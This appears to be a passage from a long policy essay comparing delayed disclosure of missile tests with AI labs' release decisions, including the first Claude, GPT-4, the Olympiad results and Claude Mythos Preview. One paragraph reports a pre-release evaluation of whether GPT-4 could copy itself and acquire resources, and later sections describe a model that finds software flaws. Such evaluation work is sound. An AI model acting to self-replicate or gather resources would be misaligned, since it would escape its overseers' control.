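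An accident in the same month as the HAWC flight showed that silence can be dangerous when the rival has seen the missile. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The two countries have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate. Alberque and colleagues rank it among the most serious recent crises between the two countries, and recommend extending the Hague Code to cruise missiles.

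### China's flight around the globe

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket carrying a nuclear-capable glide vehicle, which travelled around the world in low orbit and landed within about two dozen miles of its target. The Pentagon later reported that the weapon flew about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes and came down inside China (quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*). The Soviet Union had deployed a similar system, called fractional orbital bombardment, without a hypersonic glider. Such weapons can approach from the south and avoid the American warning radars, most of which cover the Arctic.

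China usually announces launches of its Long March rockets, but it kept this one quiet, according to AFP's *China tested new space capability with hypersonic missile* (2021). The Financial Times exposed it on 16 October, nearly twelve weeks after the flight, and reported that China's progress had surprised American intelligence. Four days later, the newspaper reported that China had conducted a second test on 13 August. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, according to Bugos's *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (2021).

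Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on 18 October. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on October 18, 2021* (2021), he described a routine test of a reusable spacecraft that would make space travel cheaper. Asked whether this was the missile in the newspaper's story, he said it was not a missile. The Financial Times had first dated the test to August, and the ministry said its spacecraft had flown in July, according to the South China Morning Post's *China did not test hypersonic nuclear missile, foreign ministry says*. The ministry was right about the month of the first flight, but it did not explain the reported August test.

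In November the Financial Times added that the glide vehicle had released a projectile over the South China Sea. *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (Bugos, 2022) reported that China's embassy in Washington said it was "not aware" of the test, a month after the ministry had called it routine. Outside experts could not identify the object. Marco Langbroek, who tracks military satellites, suggested it might have been a missile, a spent rocket stage or a discarded service module.

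The spacecraft story was somewhat plausible, since weapons experts told Axios that the technology was similar to that of the American Space Shuttle. But China offered this explanation only after American officials had described a weapon, and outsiders had little reason to believe it. A notice before the launch would have made the story more credible, because a government that lies in a notice has to do so before it knows what foreign sensors will record. If China had belonged to the Hague Code, it would have had to announce the launch in advance, whether the rocket was carrying a weapon or a spacecraft.

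### Alarm and spending

Axios' *Top general* (2021) reports that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said in an interview on 27 October that the test was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, set off the space race and made Americans fear they had fallen behind. Joshua Pollack, an expert on nuclear proliferation, objected that the Soviets had been first with Sputnik, while the Chinese flight, apart from the weapon it carried, was "old hat" for the United States. A week later Milley conceded much of this, saying that Sputnik had been new in 1957, whereas the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years. He also asked for clearer communication with China (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*).

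Other officers were less inclined to play the test down. General John Hyten, Milley's deputy, described the flight to CBS. When asked whether the vehicle had hit its target, he answered "Close enough" (CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*). Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded U.S. nuclear forces, told senators the following May that no nation had ever demonstrated such a capability (The Washington Times, 2022).

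The exposure seems to have changed what at least one official said in public. *U.S. Hypersonic Capabilities Advance* (Bugos, 2021) reports that on 21 September 2021 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall doubted that hypersonic weapons were the most cost-effective choice for the United States. By 30 November he was telling Reuters that there was an arms race in quality and that the United States had not done enough. Kendall may already have known in September about the Chinese test, because he spoke that month of possible Chinese strikes from space, although he later denied hinting at anything specific. If he knew, the publicity affected his message more than the test itself did.

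The effect on spending is less clear. The administration had requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic weapons in May 2021, before the Chinese flight. *Congress Authorizes Accelerated Hypersonics Plan* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Congress approved or increased almost every item that December. It authorised $37 million for HAWC on top of the $10 million that DARPA had asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2022) reports that the following year's request was $4.7 billion, nearly a quarter higher. But the Trump administration had begun the faster programme, and Russia already had a glide vehicle in service. Congress also cut the money to buy ARRW missiles, whose flight tests had failed that year. The exposure probably strengthened support for a build-up already under way.

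It is also unclear how much of the alarm came from the secrecy, since a weapon that can circle the globe would have worried American commanders even if China had announced it. China's ICBM test of September 2024 is a rough comparison. The missile flew more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, China's first such test there since 1980, and China reportedly warned the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand beforehand. The test still caused concern in the region, but Alberque and colleagues treat the warning as a hopeful sign. However, an ordinary ICBM is much less surprising than an orbital glider, so the warning can't be the only reason for the calmer tone.

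### What a private message could have done

Officials could have told Moscow about HAWC without telling the public. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that the two risk reduction centres sometimes exchange messages that no treaty requires. A short message could have said that the United States would test an unarmed conventional missile off its west coast that week. This could have kept Russian officers from misreading the launch, which silence could not do. No public account mentions such a message.

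The message would have made the test easier for a rival to observe, by telling it when and where to point its sensors. This risk may be one reason China has avoided a notification agreement with the United States. The worry is greater for a secret prototype than for a Minuteman, whose performance Russia has had decades to study.

Private notices also don't slow an arms race. They reassure a rival that a launch is not an attack, but the rival may still want to counter the new weapon. Secrecy may delay that reaction for as long as it lasts. China's secrecy lasted less than three months before American officials and unnamed intelligence sources told the world what China had built.

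## Delays tried by AI labs: the first Claude, GPT-4 and mathematics results

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, held back its first chatbot for most of a year. That was much longer than the Pentagon's silence about HAWC or China's about its orbital glider. OpenAI spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for release. Both companies gave the danger of an AI race as one reason for waiting. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT while both models were still unreleased, and the race began despite the delays.

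### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Anthropic wanted to work with the most capable models because it believed some dangers appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. But it feared that such work would speed up the spread of dangerous technology, so it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

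Anthropic thus withheld both the model and the news of what it could do. (With Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it announced the capability and withheld only the model.)

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME. The company then had roughly 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that releasing Claude would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. NDTV reported that he gave the same reason for the delay on a podcast in early 2026, adding that a race might not have left Anthropic enough time to build its systems safely.

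Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said on the podcast that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Both judgments assume that the public would have taken to Claude as it took to ChatGPT, which was far from certain in 2022. The decision also helped Anthropic's reputation, since many people concerned with AI safety saw it as proof that the company put safety ahead of money. Despite the delay, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by 2024.

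The benefit to the rest of the world is harder to judge. Amodei estimated that it "probably" gained a few months. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Even a few months may be an overestimate. OpenAI took about half a year to release GPT-4 after training ended. If Anthropic had needed as long, Claude would have come out at about the same time as ChatGPT, or later.

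The delay could also do little to persuade competitors to hold back, because Anthropic did not publish its explanation until March 2023, when the race had already begun. Until then competitors could not respond to its restraint, just as Moscow could not respond to the Pentagon's silence about HAWC. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down or fails to follow through. Anthropic's delay was costly in a looser sense, because the company gave up revenue, and that gives outsiders more reason to believe in its caution.

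### What the forecasters told OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it let more than 50 outside experts try the model in private. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources on its own. The group found it ineffective at this, but the result was preliminary because the group had no access to the final version and could not train the model further for the task.

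The system card has a short section on "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch itself would affect the race. It chose them for their record in forecasting competitions, not for their knowledge of AI. It asked how changes to the timing, the publicity and the way of selling the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce it, including these two:

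- delaying GPT-4 by another six months;
- publicising it more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3, its 2020 model.

OpenAI cautioned, based on its recent launches, that quiet publicity has limited effect, especially when a product gives people easy access to something new. According to a separate analysis, GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by raising demand there for competing products.

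The section gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasters expected another six months of delay to slow competitors by a week or a year. OpenAI also called its methods experimental. Still, this is rare evidence, because a developer asked in advance how its launch would affect competitors and then published the answer.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023. A quiet launch was hardly possible by then, with tens of millions of people already using ChatGPT. The six months OpenAI did take are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Three people with knowledge of the company told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it had planned all along to release GPT-4 in early 2023 (Roose, 2023, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*). As with DARPA's usual lag in announcing HAWC flights, it is hard to separate deliberate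 delay from the time the work would have taken anyway.

### How ChatGPT ended the restraint

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some employees were confused because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4. According to Roose's sources, some of the executives feared that competitors would release chatbots first, and they also expected user feedback on an older model to help improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3, and it came out as ChatGPT thirteen days after the instruction. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-4, its stronger model, when ChatGPT started the race.

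Some observers have speculated that OpenAI heard about the unreleased Claude and hurried as a result, though nobody at OpenAI has confirmed this. If they are right, Anthropic's secrecy backfired, because OpenAI knew enough to feel threatened but had not been told that Anthropic was waiting on purpose.

OpenAI expected little from the launch, but a million people signed up in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then tried to keep the success quiet. When the company's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. Altman also publicly called the product "incredibly limited". By February it had more than 30 million users, Roose reported. OpenAI probably had this experience, among others, in mind when it wrote that quiet publicity has limits.

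Google's reaction is the best documented. Its managers declared a "code red". That December, Grant and Metz reported that the company had reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, including people from its Trust and Safety department, which deals with harmful content. A panel of senior executives met within two weeks of the launch to review product plans. Google's founders, who had left daily management in 2019, returned for strategy meetings, and the company planned to show more than 20 new products during 2023. According to a slide presentation described in a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald, Google would prioritize factual accuracy and safety for its search chatbot. It would hold some other products to a lower safety standard, trying to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation but not insisting on preventing them.

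Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and the Chinese search company Baidu prepared a chatbot for March. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, that same month, according to the AI Now Institute. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", because the product still had many problems. That is about as much time as Amodei thinks the world gained from Anthropic's delay.

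### A product and a test result

Google already knew before ChatGPT's release that such a chatbot was possible. Its researchers had invented the underlying technology, and it had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had offered to only a few people. Google learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, which it could not have learned from a published test score.

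Earlier events in 2022 support the reading that competitors changed their plans when a product succeeded with the public and threatened Google's search business. Many people heard that summer that Google had an impressive chatbot, LaMDA, after one of its engineers wrongly claimed it was sentient. There are no reports that this caused an emergency at other companies like the one at Google in December. Releasing a product was not enough either. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flopped, and the company withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days.

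Keeping GPT-4's test results secret could not have prevented this race. Only holding back the product might have, and that is far more expensive than delaying an announcement. DARPA had no customers waiting for HAWC, so it could not lose any to a rival that flew a scramjet first.

The effects of products and test results are sometimes hard to separate. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared his own "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Goldman attributes Gemini's momentum partly to strong scores on standard tests and partly to its growth to 650 million monthly users. Because the scores and the product came out together, nobody can tell which alarmed OpenAI more.

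### The Olympiad announcements of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave that year's problems to an experimental model. Both models solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Of the 630 students, 67 won gold. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that neither model used the internet or other tools.

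The Olympiad results were not accompanied by a product release. An OpenAI researcher said that the company would not release anything so good at mathematics for several months. The organisers had asked AI companies to hold back their results for a while so that the students could enjoy the attention, which made the Olympiad a small trial of coordinated delay among rival companies.

The companies gave different accounts of the request. The statements in the table come from Willison and from a news story, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

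| Company | What it said the organisers had asked | When it announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To wait until after the award ceremony | Saturday 19 July, soon after the ceremony |
| Google DeepMind | To wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their due | Monday 21 July |
| Harmonic, a smaller AI company | To wait until 28 July | Planned to keep to 28 July |

OpenAI's account changed slightly. Its researcher Noam Brown first wrote that the company had not been in touch with the IMO and that he had spoken to "one organizer". He later described the organizer as a member of the IMO board and said that nobody had asked OpenAI to wait any longer.

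All three accounts could be roughly true. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, the organisers gave the date of 28 July to the companies cooperating with them. OpenAI wasn't one of these companies. The IMO had invited it two months earlier to take part in a version where models write proofs in a formal computer language, but OpenAI had declined. It may therefore never have received the request with the date. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the board's request applied to "all AI labs".

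After OpenAI's announcement, the organisers released the cooperating companies from the 28 July date on Monday 21 July, and Google DeepMind made its own announcement a week earlier than planned. One of the IMO's graders complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that OpenAI had published within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of another company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

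The companies that cooperated with the IMO benefited from it. IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, so Hassabis could call the result official, whereas OpenAI relied on three former medallists. The grader thought even "officially graded" was misleading, because consulting a few individual graders is very different from going through the contest's full marking procedure. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, also said his organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used and whether humans had helped. Outsiders could read the published proofs but had to rely on the companies' accounts of how the models had produced them.

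Everybody had heard the request to wait for the ceremony, and OpenAI, Google and Harmonic all did. The longer wait depended on a date that OpenAI may never have received and had certainly not agreed to. OpenAI announced its result two days before Google and got the first headlines for an identical score, and the organisers could not penalise it. The stakes were low and the delay was a courtesy to teenagers, so the episode can't show whether companies would wait longer for safety. It does suggest that one company outside an agreement to wait can lead its main competitor to stop waiting within days.

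### A rumour and the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, can produce infinite speeds. The company had started work on the problem a week earlier.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem started because of a rumour. In mid-August, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to prove a related result. They were collaborating privately and wanted to turn the machine-written argument into a readable paper before publishing. On 1 September, people at OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The company then set its new model to work on all the open ones, according to OpenAI's *On the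 Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents, copies of the model working together, found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. OpenAI executives said this cost millions of dollars.

The rumour was wrong, and OpenAI had spent millions trying to match a result that did not yet exist. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a simpler problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

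The two sides disagree about what happened next. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that either the pair would post their result and OpenAI would post its own the next day, or he alone would write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He also says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. By Buckmaster's account, when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

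Buckmaster had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and asked whether the company had trained its model on them. OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the relevant records are on OpenAI's servers.

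Both sides agree that OpenAI began its work after hearing about somebody else's progress. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a result and waited so that they could present it properly. The delay exposed them to a competitor with far more computing power, and they ended up publishing rough papers in a hurry. OpenAI announced its result 12 hours after they did, Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI hurried too, and described its result to journalists before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted proofs that anyone could check by computer.

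OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize, so the prize money can't explain the rush. The company gained public credit and showed customers and competitors what its next model could do. It also said the public should know how fast AI is progressing, which is a reason for prompt disclosure in general. OpenAI had begun training the new model on 28 August, and people outside the company learned what it could do eleven days later. If OpenAI had delayed as long as Anthropic did in 2022, they would have waited until the following summer.

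ChatGPT's competitors reacted to a successful product, but in this episode a rumour set off a large effort before there was any product or even a published result. Brodie thought secrecy was partly meant to avoid this kind of emulation. The reaction was also faster. Google took about four months to answer ChatGPT with Bard, while OpenAI had a proof within days of hearing the rumour. The comparison exaggerates OpenAI's speed, because OpenAI already had the model and only had to apply it to a well-known problem, whereas Google had to turn a research system into a product. Still, a lab in OpenAI's position can now respond to some kinds of news in less than the two weeks that the Pentagon stayed silent.

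Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem first, researchers may stop telling one another about promising ideas. Such secrecy would leave outsiders knowing less without slowing anyone down, since each group would be hiding its work in order to win.

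## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced and the model withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in almost any software, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to just over fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before anyone else had a similar tool. Anthropic described the model's abilities at length, which it had not done with the first Claude.

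### Six weeks of use inside the company

Anthropic made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026). That was 42 days before the announcement, three times as long as the public waited for news of HAWC. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that, before the internal release, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done before. Anthropic writes that it still found some problems in its safety processes after internal use began.

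Many of the partner organisations had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the access programme. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and had let outside groups, including government organisations, test it. Anthropic therefore began with confidential disclosure and moved to restricted access when it told the public.

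An accidental leak gave the public an early hint. Documents about the model reached Fortune in late March, and a post on a small website, Foxxelabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks* (2026), was discussing them by about 27 March. The documents described a new class of model "larger than Opus", Anthropic's top class until then, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese reactions. (In a separate accident that month, Anthropic published more than 500,000 lines of source code from its programming tool, Claude Code.)

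Competitors had about eleven days' warning that a stronger model existed. The leak may have brought the announcement forward, but it can't have been the reason for the programme, because partners were probably already working when the documents came out.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic said the model did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

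The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

The system card was 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the launch a departure from how companies had previously released such models. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold this one. The company withheld the model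 at its own discretion and could have reversed that decision in the same way.

### Time to repair

Anthropic handled the individual flaws through coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Publishing first would let attackers use the flaw against everyone still running the faulty version.

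Anthropic gave technical details only for flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of its report on the flaw. The hash does not reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by 7 April and has not changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, which outsiders can judge only by reading the report. The Pentagon could have made its later account of the HAWC flight easier to believe by first publishing a hash of the flight's date and result.

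Coordinated disclosure explains why Anthropic kept the details secret, but not why it announced the model. The company could have reported the flaws one by one without mentioning what had found them. Anthropic says that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, and that the whole software industry had to prepare. A software maker can repair a single flaw without knowing how it was found, but it is unlikely to hire more staff or speed up its updates unless it knows that many more reports are coming.

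Anthropic wanted the software flaws it knew about to become useless to attackers, whereas the owner of Green and Long's technique for disabling missiles would want the technique to keep working. Telling the software's makers about the flaws achieved Anthropic's aim without giving up any military advantage.

The announcement did have a drawback, because it revealed to competitors and criminals that such a model existed. By Brodie's reasoning, that may have been the most important secret about it. Anthropic judged that both groups would find out soon anyway.

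In April, outsiders could verify only part of Anthropic's account. Anyone could inspect the repaired flaws, and the partners could try the model themselves. But the figure of "thousands" rested on Anthropic's word, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies best placed to confirm it, had a commercial interest because they all sell access to the model through their cloud services.

### How Chinese analysts read it

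Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, and no Chinese company was among the launch partners. Even so, ChinaTalk found that few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do.

Some thought the decision was right. A pseudonymous author in GeekPark, a technology outlet, argued that defenders would act only if the threat was made public, but that releasing the model could set off a chain of disasters. The author added that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was correct. A security researcher using the name Wen'an told another outlet that Mythos mattered mainly because it let unskilled people carry out attacks that once took experts months. Wen'an thought it made sense to let large companies examine their own systems first.

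Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC saw a threat to Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals, which use much of the same open-source software as Western ones. Chinese security firms could not use Mythos to look for flaws in that software, so the analysts expected China to spend more on defence, stay exposed for longer and fall further behind in security technology.

This objection is partly right. When the makers of Linux or FFmpeg publish a fix, Chinese users can install it the same day as everyone else. But nobody with access to Mythos had much reason to examine software that only Chinese companies make. Restricted access gave a head start to the defenders Anthropic chose, and a government outside that group could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic or the US government would also use the model for attack.

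Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, was more cynical. It imagined Anthropic telling companies that hostile states would soon have such a model, then selling them protection, with priority based on how much they paid and whether they shared its values. It also predicted that once the leading labs stopped selling their best models, labs with weaker ones would fall behind, because they could no longer train on the leading models' answers and would find it harder to learn how those models solved problems. If that is right, labs slow imitators more by withholding a model than by withholding news of it.

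None of these writers reported that a Chinese lab had changed its plans because of Mythos. Their articles show how analysts interpreted the announcement, and any effect on the speed of Chinese development is inferred from them.

### What came of it

The repairs are the clearest result, but it is harder to say how many attacks they prevented. A flaw that survived 16 years of testing might have gone unnoticed for many more if no model had found it, or an attacker may have secretly known about it for years.

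Anthropic did not withhold this level of capability for long. It had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, then offer models as capable as Mythos more widely once the safeguards worked. By July it had launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they are identical except that Fable 5, the one for general use, does not respond to prompts about subjects such as computer security and biology. The US government later imposed its own restrictions on Anthropic's models. In October Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing with a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

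The effect on rival labs is uncertain. By mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had helped a researcher find a weakness in a cryptographic scheme that Mythos had also attacked. But developers were already improving such skills in their models before April, and OpenAI would probably have built a model like this anyway. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, but nothing comparable connects a competitor's decision to the Mythos announcement.

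### The attack on HAWK

The scheme was HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or message is genuine. Future quantum computers could forge most of the signatures now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements in an open competition. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates NIST advanced to the third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

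HAWK disguises a highly regular lattice, a grid of points in a space with many dimensions. An attacker has to undo the disguise to forge signatures. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker search in about half as many dimensions, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK. Mythos Preview found one while working with one researcher who was not an expert in this field. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

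For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a practice target, the expected work of finding the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far beyond any computer, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a newsletter from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum. The designers could have restored the original strength by roughly doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its compactness.

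Anthropic has not said exactly when it found the attack. It told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to partners in the US government and industry. On 28 July it published the result and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. The designers therefore knew four to about eight weeks before the public did. Within about five hours of the posting, another cryptographer reported that the attack was valid. The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after the posting.

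Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the wait protected no users, but it gave the designers time to check the mathematics, which is probably why they could decide so quickly in public. Checking can take much longer than discovery. In a related project, Mythos needed about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month verifying the method.

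Anthropic almost lost its claim to be first while it waited. The researcher who used GPT-5.6 had found a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had also come very close, and a human researcher reached results similar to the model's later that week. The first discoverer can't keep a finding secret for long if several other groups are close to making it.

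### When a delay ends

A delay tied to a fix can end once the maker has released the fix and users have had time to install it, because secrecy then protects hardly anyone. Outsiders can also judge from the dates whether the wait was reasonable. The silence about HAWC had no such end point, because no particular event would have shown that tensions with Russia were low enough to disclose the test.

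The table compares HAWC with what Anthropic held back in 2026.

| What the owner held back | What would end the delay | Who can tell that this has happened |
|---|---|---|
| News of the HAWC flight | Calmer relations with Russia | Nobody with any certainty |
| Details of a software flaw | The maker releases a repair | Anyone who reads the update |
| The attack on HAWK | The designers finish checking it | The designers and Anthropic |
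| Mythos Preview itself | Safeguards are good enough for general use | Mainly Anthropic |

The model stays dangerous however many existing flaws software makers fix, because programmers keep writing new software with new flaws. Anthropic therefore tied the model's wider release to its own safeguards, which outsiders were much less able to judge than whether a fix existed.

A repair can also take years. In July Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people relied on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that this had happened. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the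 findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Three days earlier, Shao (2026) had reported in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* that the National Security Agency was calling for a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

The repair here is to replace the mathematics that a great many systems rely on. The two companies brought forward the deadline for their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, and other organisations may well need longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, replacing the encryption will not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so nobody outside can work out how long they kept the findings secret. The government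 also has a say in the timing, so when the delay ends may depend on politics as well as on repairs.

### The delays Anthropic announced in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other steps as a demonstration of the rules he wanted Congress to adopt for the whole industry. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Ortutay (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that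 no accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, for no fixed length of time, until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, combined the two into a six-week release delay, but also quoted Amodei's description of the release pause. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

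The training delay is in effect a postponed test. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Anthropic gave up knowledge as well as sales, much as the Air Force gave up knowledge when it put off the Minuteman launch. The delay lasts until at least January and has no maximum length, because Anthropic said it would extend it if its safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists a further restriction. After training a model that sets a new high in capability, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it to help develop later ones.

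Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike the decision to hold back the first Claude, this decision became public while competitors could still respond to it. The day before, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which does not suggest that the company was slowing down.

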